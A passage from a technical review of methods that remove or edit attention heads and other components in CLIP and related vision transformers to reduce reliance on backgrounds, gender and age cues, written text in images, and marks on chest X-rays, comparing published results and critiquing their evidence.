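It is unclear which images these figures describe. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 images for Waterbirds, the size of the training split. Most birds in that split are on their usual background, which could explain the unmodified model's average accuracy of 84.8%. But the worst-group figure of 38.1% does not correspond to a whole number of images in either mismatched training group (184 and 56 images), so it may come from another split.

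### Retraining the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, start from a similar idea but change the encoder itself. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared each composite's vector with the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the background alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B-16 and 0.66 for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. A CLIP vector is therefore roughly an object part plus a background part.

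The method pastes the same bird onto many random backgrounds and averages the encoder's vectors for these images. The bird's contribution is the same in each vector, while the differences between backgrounds largely cancel in the average. Further training then adjusts the encoder until the bird's vector is close to this average on any background.

For zero-shot classification with ViT-B-16, this raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 72.1% and average accuracy from 74.5% to 87.3%. A linear classifier trained on the new vectors reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.1%, and still reached 91.8% when its training data contained no mismatched birds.

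The retraining needs outlines of the birds but no background labels. Retraining with as few as 50 birds came within three points of the results from the full set when each bird appeared on enough backgrounds. With rough bounding boxes instead of outlines, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.6% to 82.5%. Zaazou and Thomas made their training composites from CUB and Places, the two collections behind Waterbirds, so the test images are unusually similar to the training ones. They also acknowledge that the retrained encoder is worse at recognising backgrounds, which matters for other tasks that use it.

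### Which scores are comparable

The table covers the base-sized models, for which most of the methods have a Waterbirds result:

| Method | Model | What it requires | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked heads, rerun | ViT-B-16 | A person to read descriptions | 49.7 → 62.3 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, removal only | ViT-B-16 | Class and background labels | 49.7 → 62.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, full | ViT-B-16 | Class and background labels, lists of visual differences | 49.7 → 73.3 |
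| Zhao and colleagues | ViT-B-32 | Unlabelled images, a known cue | 38.1 → 60.7 |
| Zaazou and Thomas, zero-shot | ViT-B-16 | Outlines of birds, retraining | 51.3 → 72.1 |

The three results from *Debiasing CLIP* are directly comparable because they use the same model, prompts and test images. They can also be roughly compared with Zaazou and Thomas's results, since the two studies' unmodified models score within two points of each other and their worst-group accuracies for RoboShot are similar (58.0% and 57.5%). However, their overall accuracies for RoboShot differ by 13 points, so the set-ups can't be identical. Retraining and the full Locate-Then-Correct method reach about the same worst-group accuracy.

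The result from Zhao and colleagues doesn't belong in the same ranking, because they used a different model and shorter prompts, possibly on different images, and started more than ten points lower. Their gain of 22.6 points is close to the 23.6 for Locate-Then-Correct, but their lower starting point left more room for improvement.

### When each choice makes sense

Reading the descriptions by hand makes sense when one can name the cue but has few or no labelled images. ViT-L has only 64 late heads to read, and removing hand-picked heads works about as well as removing automatically chosen ones, or better. The reader can also notice when a head carries something worth keeping. Locate-Then-Correct's result with predicted groups in ViT-B gives little reason to prefer it for a small model without background labels.

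If group labels are available, even for only about 50 mismatched images, Locate-Then-Correct is worth trying, mainly for its strengthening step. It keeps zero-shot classification, so it doesn't require training a classifier. With thousands of labelled images and a fixed set of classes, training a classifier that gives more weight to the mismatched groups is likely to be more accurate.

Someone with neither labels nor time to read descriptions can either have a language model rate the paths inside heads or remove background directions from the final vector. Retraining is also an option if outlines of the objects are available and the encoder doesn't need to recognise backgrounds. As with hand-picked heads, someone must still suspect that the background is misleading the model. They must also check the result on some images with mismatched backgrounds, because an edit can fail as badly as Ortho-Cali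 did in ViT-H.

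## Other cues and other image encoders

Waterbirds is an unusually simple test, with two classes and one background cue. Researchers have since removed heads to make CLIP rely less on natural habitats, gender, age and written words, and have extended the method to image encoders that have no matching text encoder. Removing heads works best against written words. It reduces gender bias without eliminating it, and removing location heads has not helped with natural backgrounds when the model chooses among 1,000 classes.

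### Natural backgrounds

Removing hand-picked location heads lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal's photographs of animals in uncommon surroundings, and so did RoboShot and Ortho-Cali. The table gives the results for these 5,926 photographs, as reported in *Debiasing CLIP*:

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| Hand-picked location heads removed | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
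| RoboShot | 53.5 | 65.8 | 72.1 |
| Ortho-Cali | 52.9 | 60.0 | 70.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

Locate-Then-Correct, which also strengthens class-relevant heads, is the only method that raised accuracy. The gains are small, about 24, 12 and 65 more photographs classified correctly. The method removed the same heads as on Waterbirds (only L23H14 in ViT-L), which put less accuracy at risk than removing every location head.

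The strengthening step needs two classes to compare, so the researchers paired each animal with the class that CLIP most often confused it with in common surroundings. CLIP's first guess then determined which pair's visual differences to strengthen. *Debiasing CLIP* doesn't report the effect of removal alone on CounterAnimal, so the gains may come entirely from the strengthening step.

A task with many classes may need information about location even when the surroundings are unusual. Suppose a photo shows a polar bear on grass, and the scores for three ImageNet classes are as follows (the numbers are invented):

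| | Polar bear | Ram | Teddy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location heads | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The grass favours "ram" over "polar bear", as a spurious cue would. But it counts even more strongly against "teddy bear", a toy that people usually photograph indoors, so CLIP correctly chooses "polar bear". If we remove the location heads, assuming their average contribution is zero, "teddy bear" wins. The background can't help in this way on Waterbirds, which has only two classes. Classifying the CounterAnimal photographs again with only its 45 animals as options would show how much of the loss comes from confusions of this kind.

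Another possible reason is that the background causes few of the errors on CounterAnimal. Agarwal and colleagues used their heatmaps to sort the errors of a ViT-B-16 model by whether it had relied on the animal or the background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with common surroundings and 46.6% of those with uncommon ones, but they attributed only 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors to the background. By those figures, background errors affected about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs, so they explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. Most errors (60.4%) were confusions between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as the poses of the flamingos.

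*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports this explanation for two larger CLIP models. Its method, OCCAM, separates the object from the background before classification, but the gaps between common and uncommon surroundings stayed at about 10 and 6 points.

However, a second experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that backgrounds matter more. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing may have distorted some objects, which would explain part of the drop. Their count of background errors may also be too low, because it includes an error only if the heatmap falls mainly on the background. Classifying these edited images after removing the location heads would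 be a more direct test than CounterAnimal, since each object appears on every background.

### Gender and occupation

CLIP also associates occupations with gender. *Debiasing CLIP* measured this on GenderBias-VL, a set of synthetic pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. The researchers chose heads using 25 occupations and tested on the other 152. CLIP classified each picture as either the true occupation or one associated with the other gender, such as "pilot" or "flight attendant".

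The bias for one occupation is the difference between CLIP's accuracy on men and its accuracy on women, ignoring the sign. If CLIP recognises 95% of male lawyers but only 60% of female ones, the bias is 35 points. The table gives the average for the ten occupations where the unmodified model was most biased, with the average for all test occupations in brackets. Lower is better:

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
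|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.0 (16.3) | 54.7 (12.9) | 67.7 (15.2) |
| Hand-picked gender heads removed | 42.2 (11.0) | 42.7 (10.2) | 57.8 (12.7) |
| Locate-Then-Correct, removal only | 43.9 (10.9) | 43.7 (10.7) | 59.5 (12.4) |
| Locate-Then-Correct, full | 10.0 (9.4) | 18.0 (9.8) | 27.4 (10.1) |
| Full method on random heads | 30.5 (12.2) | 35.3 (14.6) | 33.4 (15.0) |

As on Waterbirds, removing heads helps, but strengthening accounts for most of the improvement. When removal is the only edit, choosing the heads by hand or by counting gives almost the same results.

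The last row shows a problem with the ten-occupation figures. Applying the full method to random heads lowered them more than removing the right heads did. This is probably partly because the ten occupations were selected for having the largest gaps in the unmodified model, so almost any change is likely to shrink those gaps. *Debiasing CLIP* also doesn't report the accuracies behind the gaps, so some may have shrunk only because CLIP got worse at recognising one gender.

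The averages over all occupations don't have the selection problem. Removing hand-picked heads lowered these averages by 2.5 to 5.3 points. Removing random heads made the average worse in ViT-L and hardly changed it in ViT-H, but also lowered it in ViT-B.

Even an unbiased model would not score zero on this measure. The test set has 5,093 pictures, or about 17 of each gender per occupation. If a model were right 90% of the time for both genders and the pictures were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points. The gap would be smaller if the men and women were generated in matched scenes. So the averages near 10 may reflect little real bias.

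A second test used image search. CLIP ranked the pictures by similarity to an occupation, and the researchers measured the gender balance of the top K results:

MaxSkew@K = max_g log(r_g / 0.5)

Here r_g is the share of the top K pictures that show gender g. A balanced list scores 0, and a list of seven men and three women scores log(0.7 / 0.5) ≈ 0.34. The published tables multiply these scores by 100. Averaged over all occupations, MaxSkew@10 was between 27.1 and 29.9 for the unmodified models, between 23.3 and 26.1 after removing hand-picked heads, and between 21.4 and 22.6 with the full Locate-Then-Correct method. Ten pictures drawn at random from a large balanced collection would score about 21 on average, so the full method left little measurable skew.

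FairFace tests whether heads chosen on generated workers also carry gender in photographs of real faces. The researchers searched 10,954 photographs for "A photo of a [concept] person", with ten concepts such as "good", "evil", "smart" and "criminal". They kept the heads from GenderBias-VL and only removed them, since there were no occupations to strengthen. The table gives MaxSkew@1000:

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
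|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.3 | 30.1 | 13.3 |
| Hand-picked heads removed | 16.8 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, removal only | 16.8 | 26.2 | 12.0 |

In ViT-B, a score of 31.3 corresponds to about 68% of one gender among the top results, and a score of 16.8 corresponds to about 59%. This is good evidence that the removed heads carry gender in general and not just a quirk of the generated pictures. The effect is much smaller in ViT-L, and ViT-H had little skew to begin with.

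### Gender and age in FACET

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for gender and age heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L. They used 25,416 photographs from FACET, a benchmark annotated with people's occupation, gender and apparent age, and had CLIP choose among 42 occupations. CLIP classified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors, compared with 39.4% and 37.2% of the male doctors.

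To find the heads, Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's contribution over all photographs of an occupation. They compared this average with text vectors for that occupation and for each gender or age group. A head became a candidate if it passed two thresholds for at least one occupation: its average had to be clearly more similar to one demographic group than to the next closest, and more than negligibly similar to the occupation. They also added 42 occupations and six demographic groups to TextSpan's pool of descriptions, so that a head could get a label such as "female" if that explained more of its variation than the usual descriptions.

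They measured bias with Cramér's V, which shows how strongly two categories are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For the photographs of one occupation, one counts how often CLIP predicts each class for each gender. If O is a count and E is the count expected if gender made no difference, then

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (N · (min(G, K) − 1)))

with N photographs, G demographic groups and K predicted classes. For two genders, this reduces to √(χ² / N). Suppose CLIP classifies 60 of 100 male doctors as doctors and 40 as nurses, but only 20 of 100 female doctors as doctors and 80 as nurses. Without any effect of gender, we would expect 40 doctors and 60 nurses in each group. Then χ² is about 33.3 and V is √(33.3 / 200) ≈ 0.41, close to the real value of 0.399 for doctors.

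The table shows the overall results of mean-ablating the candidate heads:

| | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, gender | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four gender heads removed | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads removed | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |
| Unmodified, age | 64.30% | 0.224 |
| Three age heads removed | 64.50% | 0.222 |
| Three random heads removed | 63.87% ± 0.45 | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

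The random heads come from the same layers as the chosen ones. For gender, each of ten draws took two heads from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23. The fall of 0.019 is far outside the variation between random draws, so removing four random late heads would not have had the same effect.

Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the one that gave the lowest V without lowering accuracy, using the same photographs on which they report the results. The reported V is therefore probably a little too favourable, and accuracy could not have fallen, because the search excluded any pair that lowered it. The control does not correct for this, because the random draws were not optimised in the same way. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge the circularity but argue that the thresholds only select among heads already ranked by another measure, and that the TextSpan labels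 provide independent support. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and testing on the rest would be more convincing.

It is also unclear what the overall V measures. Yasser and colleagues say their search uses the average V over the occupations with significant bias, which number 19 for gender. But only two occupations have a V above 0.3 (nurse at 0.450 and doctor at 0.399), so an average over 19 could not be as high as 0.381. The figure may instead come from one table that pools all occupations. In that case, even a perfect classifier would have a positive V whenever the photographs show more men in some jobs and more women in others.

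The results for single occupations are clearer. Removing all four gender heads raised the share of female doctors classified as doctors from 13.4% to 29.6% and lowered the share classified as nurses from 78.2% to 55.3%. Predictions for male doctors changed by less than three percentage points. Most of the effect came from one head, L23H4. Removing it alone lowered V for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237. It also accounted for most of the improvement for craftsmen, an occupation in which CLIP often classified women as sellers.

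Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, because CLIP now classified more of them as doctors. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias, 11 gained accuracy and seven lost it. Yasser and colleagues warn that removing a head can shift bias from one group to another. They therefore present ablation as a way to find out what a head does, not to make CLIP fair.

The results for age are much weaker. The clearest age bias was for guards. CLIP recognised them in 89.3% of the photographs of young guards but only 44.8% of those of older guards. Removing the three age heads did not change the figure for older guards. One of the three is L23H4, and removing the set lowered the V for gender by 0.015, far more than it lowered the V for age. Yasser and colleagues suggest that information about age is spread over many heads, but say that their ranking may be worse at finding age heads. There are only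 29 photographs of older guards, too few to detect a small improvement.

### Written words

A typographic attack adds misleading text to a picture so that CLIP classifies the picture by the text. For example, adding "$$$" to a picture of a dog makes CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. CLIP seems especially vulnerable to text. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers do, but performs significantly worse when pictures contain writing.

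In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) removed the heads that attend to text in images. To find these heads without TextSpan labels, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the image patches fell on the text. A few heads in the second half of the network scored well above the rest. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they removed each one whose removal improved accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point, or after too many heads in a row had failed to help.

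Unlike mean-ablation of direct contributions, this edit sets what a head writes to the class token to zero and lets the later layers run on the result, so it also removes some of the head's indirect effects. It can also target earlier heads. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head, L6H5, is outside the last four layers, so a list of late heads would not include it.

The evidence that L6H5 responds to writing comes from its attention and doesn't depend on a text pool. The head attends more to patches when a picture contains writing, and this alone separates pictures with and without added text fairly well (0.887 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ordinary photographs with high attention often had watermarks or copyright tags. When Hufe and colleagues varied how much the selected heads attended to the patches, the attacks grew stronger with more attention and weaker with less.

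The table gives accuracy before and after removal. The first three rows use ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, and the last row tests whether CLIP can pick the word shown in a picture from a short list:

| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 74.4 → 75.0 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| Images with a misleading word | 46.9 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 54.1 → 75.3 |
| Misleading word blurred instead | 46.9 → 68.5 | 51.9 → 75.1 | 54.1 → 80.0 |
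| Recognising words | 55.5 → 25.0 | 65.8 → 35.5 | 63.5 → 51.3 |

Removing the heads recovered almost three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the attack, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Accuracy suffered only when the task required reading, where the two smaller models lost about 30 points. These results are much better than those from removing location heads on CounterAnimal, probably because recognising an everyday object rarely requires reading but is often easier with its surroundings in view.

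Hufe and colleagues remove only 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 in ViT-L. They give the total for ViT-L as 288, which would mean 12 heads in each of its 24 layers. The standard ViT-L has 16 per layer, or 384 in total, so the share removed is 7.6%, not the published 10.1%.

Head removal also improves accuracy on real photographs of objects with handwritten notes. On three such collections, it raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0%, from 50.6% to 60.6% and from 61.8% to 76.4%. Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token for the text prompt, reached 62.2%, 82.8% and 71.8%. Head removal did better on the first and third collections but far worse on the second, which has only 180 images.

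*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tried a finer edit. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Suppressing the text-related directions in CLIP's last layer raised accuracy from 66% to 72%, from 54% to 79% and from 63% to 67% on the same three benchmarks. The accuracies before the edit differ from those Hufe and colleagues reported for the unmodified model, so the gains are not directly comparable.

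Hufe and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP for skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, adding a misleading label lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the text-reading heads raised it back to 81.4%. Removing the heads also raised accuracy on the clean images slightly, to 84.4%.

Blurring text found by a separate detector works better than removing heads, as the table shows, and it left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged. But the detector has to run on every image, while the head edit is made only once. The head edit protects only the class token. Systems such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP's vectors at the patch positions, and these still encode the text.

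### Encoders without a text encoder

Many vision transformers have no text encoder, so there are no sentence vectors to compare with a head's contribution. Some also use more complicated attention or merge patches between layers, which would require deriving a new decomposition for each design. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) address both problems in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*.

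Their first algorithm finds the decomposition automatically. It starts from the final image vector and works backwards through the operations that produced it, splitting the vector into terms at each linear operation. When it reaches a non-linear operation, it stops and keeps that operation's output as one term. For a plain vision transformer, the result is the same kind of sum over heads and MLPs that Gandelsman and colleagues derived by hand, and it also includes only direct contributions.

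The second algorithm translates the contributions into CLIP's joint image-text space. It learns a linear map f_i for each component i, so that the translated contributions add up to something close to CLIP's vector for the same image. Training minimises

1 − cos(Σ_i f_i(c_i), v_CLIP)

averaged over images, plus a penalty on any map that is far from a rotation or reflection. The penalty matters because an unrestricted map could stretch some directions and shrink others. If a component's output varies mostly with shape and only slightly with texture, such a map could make texture look dominant, and the component would get the wrong label. Rotations and reflections keep lengths and angles the same. The training requires images but no labels.

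Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the translation on DeiT, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. DeiT's classifier has a vector for each class, so TextSpan can describe a component with class names without translation. On average, 18.5% of the ten class names found this way also appeared after translation, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% with one shared map. The 18.5% overlap is far above chance for 1,000 classes, but still low. Some mismatches are between related classes, but a single label for a DeiT component is clearly less reliable than one for a CLIP head.

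They also replaced labels with scores, because they found that many components often encode the same property and that one component can encode several. To score components for location, they used seven example texts: "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They projected the component's translated contribution and the whole translated image vector onto the space these texts span. The score is the average correlation between the two projections across images, so a component scores highly if its output changes with location in the same way as the whole image vector.

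For Waterbirds, they picked the ten components with a high score for location but not for birds, and mean-ablated them. They rebuilt the dataset to exclude backgrounds that already contained birds. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies for the four groups:

| Encoder | Worst-group accuracy | Mean background gap | Mean accuracy on usual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B-16) | 50.7 → 74.4 | 41.4 → 9.1 | 93.4 → 83.6 |
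| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 22.8 → 12.5 | 98.8 → 97.6 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 2.3 | 98.4 → 95.0 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 2.8 → 1.4 | 99.7 → 99.3 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 12.8 → 9.5 | 99.2 → 99.2 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 17.8 → 12.9 | 96.5 → 95.2 |

Worst-group accuracy rose for all six encoders, so the approach is not specific to CLIP. The encoders' accuracies are harder to compare, because the paper doesn't explain how the models without a text encoder classified the birds. If they used a classifier trained on Waterbirds, some of the reliance on backgrounds could have come from that classifier.

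In CLIP, the edit reduced the background gap by more than three-quarters, compared with about half when Gandelsman and colleagues removed hand-picked heads from the same architecture. But accuracy on the usual backgrounds fell by almost ten points. With the four groups weighted as in the Waterbirds training split, overall accuracy would fall from about 92% to 84%, a much larger loss than from removing the hand-picked heads. Editing DINO almost closed the gap and lowered accuracy on the usual backgrounds by only about three points.

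The gap shrank by only about a quarter in Swin and MaxViT. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that single components in these larger models do not respond strongly to any one property, though several together can. In MaxViT, removing the last four layers hardly affected ImageNet accuracy, which also suggests that many components carry the same information. However, the ten components removed were a smaller share of the 134 scored in Swin and the 156 in MaxViT than of the 65 each in DeiT and DINO. Removing about 20 from Swin and 24 from MaxViT would match the share removed from the smaller models and show whether information about location is more spread out in the larger ones.

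## Testing what an ablation result shows

Removing a head can raise worst-group accuracy for reasons other than the head carrying the spurious cue, so a rise alone doesn't show that the head carried it. Removing a head that does carry the cue may have no visible effect.

### Improvements without a known cue

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed heads from CLIP models to improve image search. In this task, CLIP ranks a collection of images by their similarity to a caption. Recall at k is the percentage of captions whose matching image appears among the top k, and mean recall averages this over k = 1, 5 and 10.

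In a ViT-B model trained on Chinese captions, removing head L11H6 raised mean recall from 79.9 to 81.1 on about 1,000 validation photographs of everyday scenes, the largest gain from removing any one of the 144 heads. Removing every head whose individual removal had raised recall brought it to 82.5. On separate test images, removing the same set of heads raised recall from 81.1 to 82.6. The task involved no particular spurious cue, so a gain after removing heads does not show that one was present.

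The gain was 2.6 points on the validation images but 1.5 on the test images, probably because removing some of the heads had helped by chance. Half of the heads in the first layer counted as harmful, although removing any one of them changed mean recall by no more than 0.3 points. With 1,000 captions and three values of k, a gain of 0.1 points is about three more hits out of 3,000.

Lin and colleagues multiply a head's attention to the image patches by 0.1 instead of mean-ablating the head. They then rescale the attention weights to sum to one, so most of the attention moves to the class token. Later layers run on the altered output.

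Removing heads chosen by a search for good combinations raised English CLIP models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Locate-Then-Correct's gains on CounterAnimal were between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Because removing heads can raise accuracy by about that much on ImageNet, these gains are weak evidence that the method reduced reliance on backgrounds.

The gains on Waterbirds were much larger, and a general improvement from removing noise cannot fully explain them. Suppose a head adds noise to the margin that is unrelated to the bird or the background and accounts for half of the variance within each group. If the margins follow a normal distribution, removing the head would raise accuracy from 60% to 64% in one group and from 95% to 99% in another. But it would lower accuracy from 47.7% to about 46.7% in a third, because the noise had been pushing some images onto the right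 side of the boundary. ViT-L's worst group started at 47.7% and rose to 72.9%.

### The cue and its link to the class

A head's output can depend on the background without being much use for naming the background. Take a joint space with two dimensions, where the first entry separates "waterbird" from "landbird" and the second separates "water" from "land". The table shows two invented heads:

| | Output on water | Output on land | Removing it mainly affects |
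|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.05, 0.01) | (−0.05, −0.01) | Classifying the bird |
| Head B | (0.01, 0.05) | (−0.01, −0.05) | Naming the background |

Both heads respond only to the background. Removing head A would make bird classification depend less on water, but CLIP could still distinguish water from land. In the terms of *Debiasing CLIP*, head A encodes the association between background and class, and head B the background.

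To separate the two, the researchers had CLIP name the background instead of the bird. They took the images whose background CLIP named correctly and counted how often each head contributed most to the answer. In ViT-B, the top head was L11H6, whose descriptions include "Photo taken in Namib Desert" and "A photo of Monaco". (The paper's text calls it L11H16, but ViT-B has only 12 heads per layer.) The top head behind the errors on birds had been L10H10.

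Removing the heads chosen on the background task lowered accuracy at naming the background much more than removing the heads chosen from the bird errors did. In a third test, where CLIP had to name the bird and the background together, removing the heads chosen from the bird errors again lowered accuracy only slightly. *Debiasing CLIP* concludes that these heads hold the association between background and bird.

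Part of this result is expected from how the researchers chose the heads, since removing the heads that contribute most to naming the background should make CLIP worse at naming it. The result for the other heads is more informative. Removing them improved bird classification and left most of CLIP's ability to name backgrounds intact, so they can't be its main source of information about the background. But they don't necessarily carry a special kind of information, because head A in the table would give the same result.

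The heads behind the bird errors also look different across models. *Debiasing CLIP* scored the words in image captions by how much each contributed to the caption's match with a head's output. The top words for these heads were mostly about surroundings in ViT-B, such as "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", and mostly about birds in ViT-L, such as "beak", "warbler" and "gull".

The two searches found exactly the same heads for gender. In ViT-L, the top one is L23H4, whose descriptions include "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". Yasser and colleagues singled out a head with the same number using a different method and different photographs, which is good evidence that L23H4 carries gender. *Debiasing CLIP* suggests that the results match because gender takes up less of the picture than a background does, but does not test this. If the same heads carry both gender and its link to occupation,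 removing them to reduce stereotyping should also make CLIP worse at telling men from women. An image search for "a photo of a female doctor" might then return worse results.

### When removing a head changes nothing

Hospitals often stamp codes or patient details on chest X-rays, and a classifier might learn to rely on them. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched a ViT-B-16 trained on ImageNet, not a CLIP model, for heads that attend to these marks. In the first X-ray they examined, head L8H10 gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch with printed text in the top-left corner.

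In 123 of 200 X-rays (62%), L8H10 gave the corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre. The paper sometimes combines this count with a separate figure of 34.6%, as if the head gave that share of its attention to marks in all 123 images. Its published averages imply that the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention in those images, compared with 4.6% if attention were spread evenly.

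Muhumuza and Kalenzi then removed L8H10 from two classifiers trained on chest X-rays and compared the 123 images with the other 77:

| Edit | Predictions changed, corner-attending images | Predictions changed, other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 removed, first classifier | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10 removed, second classifier | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Three heads removed, first classifier | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

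The researchers conclude that the classifier stores the information about marks in many components, so removing a few has no specific effect. Later components could also compensate for the removed ones (self-repair), which would hide an effect. But the experiment provides little evidence for either explanation.

The test could have detected only a large effect. Removing L8H10 changed ten predictions in the first classifier and one in the second. For the first classifier, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the edit could still be changing predictions twice as often in one group as in the other.

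Another problem with the three-head test is that Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two extra heads, L7H2 and L9H3, because these heads concentrated their attention on few patches, but don't show that the heads attend to the marks. They found L8H10's behaviour in the ImageNet model, but don't report what this head attends to in the two classifiers they edited. In models they fine-tuned themselves, L8H10 kept attending to the corner in nearly all the affected images, so it may also do this in the edited classifiers.

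Perhaps the classifiers don't use the marks. A head's output also depends on its matrix W_VO, so the head can attend strongly to a patch and write almost nothing, or write the same vector for every image. Its output can also vary in a direction that doesn't affect the diagnosis. Attention to the marks is therefore a reason to suspect that the classifiers use them, but it doesn't prove that they do.

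Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested the cause of the attention in two other ways. They first covered the corner with uniform grey. Attention to the lungs rose almost eightfold, but attention to the corner rose too, because the head attended to the edges of the grey square. They then filled the corner with a texture resembling the surrounding tissue. This lowered attention to the corner in 158 of the 200 images. In the 123 corner-attending images, attention to the lungs rose to 1.52 times its previous level on average, while in the others it hardly changed (0.99 times).

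The second edit is good evidence that something in the corner draws L8H10's attention. The grey square suggests that this could be high contrast in general rather than text. Some of the increase in attention to the lungs is also automatic, because the attention weights sum to one and any weight lost from the corner must be redistributed elsewhere.

Both edits were used to measure attention, not diagnoses. Running the classifiers on the X-rays with the marks filled in would show whether they use the marks. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the lack of an effect from removing L8H10 would be expected. If the diagnoses changed, the classifiers would be using the marks, probably through other heads as well. A better test would use X-rays whose marks point to the wrong diagnosis, as Waterbirds uses birds on the wrong background.

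### Estimating total effects

A component's direct contribution omits its indirect effects through later components, so an early head that detects water can rank below a late head that only passes the information on. A component's total effect includes both. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) estimate total effects by removing many random sets of components.

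For each image, their method works as follows:

1. Pick a random 5% or 10% of the model's components, set their weights to zero and run the whole network.
2. Record the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with different random sets.
4. Use linear regression to give each component i a score w_i, so that the scores predict the margins as well as possible.

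If C′ is the set of removed components and f(C′) is the resulting margin, the fitted model is

f(C′) ≈ b + Σ w_i, summing over the components not in C′

where b is a constant. A positive score means that the component tends to help the correct class.

Removing components in groups can reveal backups that removing them one at a time would miss. Suppose the margin gains 2 points if component A or B is working, and 1 point if C is working. Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other still works, so only C appears to matter. But if each component is missing half the time, A adds 2 points in the half of cases where B is missing, so its average effect is 1 point, the same as C's.

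The result depends on how many components one removes at once. If each component is missing only 5% of the time, A's average effect falls to 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. Shah and colleagues removed 5% of the components at a time from their ImageNet models, so their scores could still understate the effects of components with good backups.

They tested the scores on new random sets of components. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the predicted and measured margins correlated at 0.65, compared with 0.34 when they removed components one at a time and added up the effects. They did not compare their scores with direct contributions, so the experiment doesn't show how badly direct contributions misrank CLIP's heads.

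The right ranking of components also depends on the planned edit. Direct contributions determine how the margin changes if one mean-ablates only those contributions, but a component's total effect matters if one removes it inside the network and reruns the later layers.

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose what to remove. They compared each component's scores on a few target images, where they wanted to improve accuracy, with its scores on reference images. They then removed the components that hurt the target images most relative to the reference images. The components were convolutional filters in the ResNets and rows of weight matrices in CLIP:

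| Model and target | Components removed | Accuracy on the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, worst group | 210 | 64 → 83 |
| ResNet-50 trained on CelebA (celebrity faces), worst group | 26 | 47 → 85 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16, misleading words added digitally | 300 | 51 → 89 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16, misleading words in real photographs | The same 300 | 54 → 86 |

The edits needed only 20 training images from each group for the ResNets and 15 pairs of images with and without added words for CLIP. Average accuracy on Waterbirds did not fall, and CLIP's accuracy on images without misleading words did not change. Overall accuracy on CelebA fell by 5%.

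A higher worst-group accuracy is not enough to identify the cue. On Waterbirds, the method picks components because removing them helps particular images, without checking whether they respond to water or land. Some of the 210 filters may carry the background, while others may favour one class or respond to something else that the difficult images share. The researchers chose the 300 CLIP components using only digitally added words, so real photographs are a better test of what those components do.

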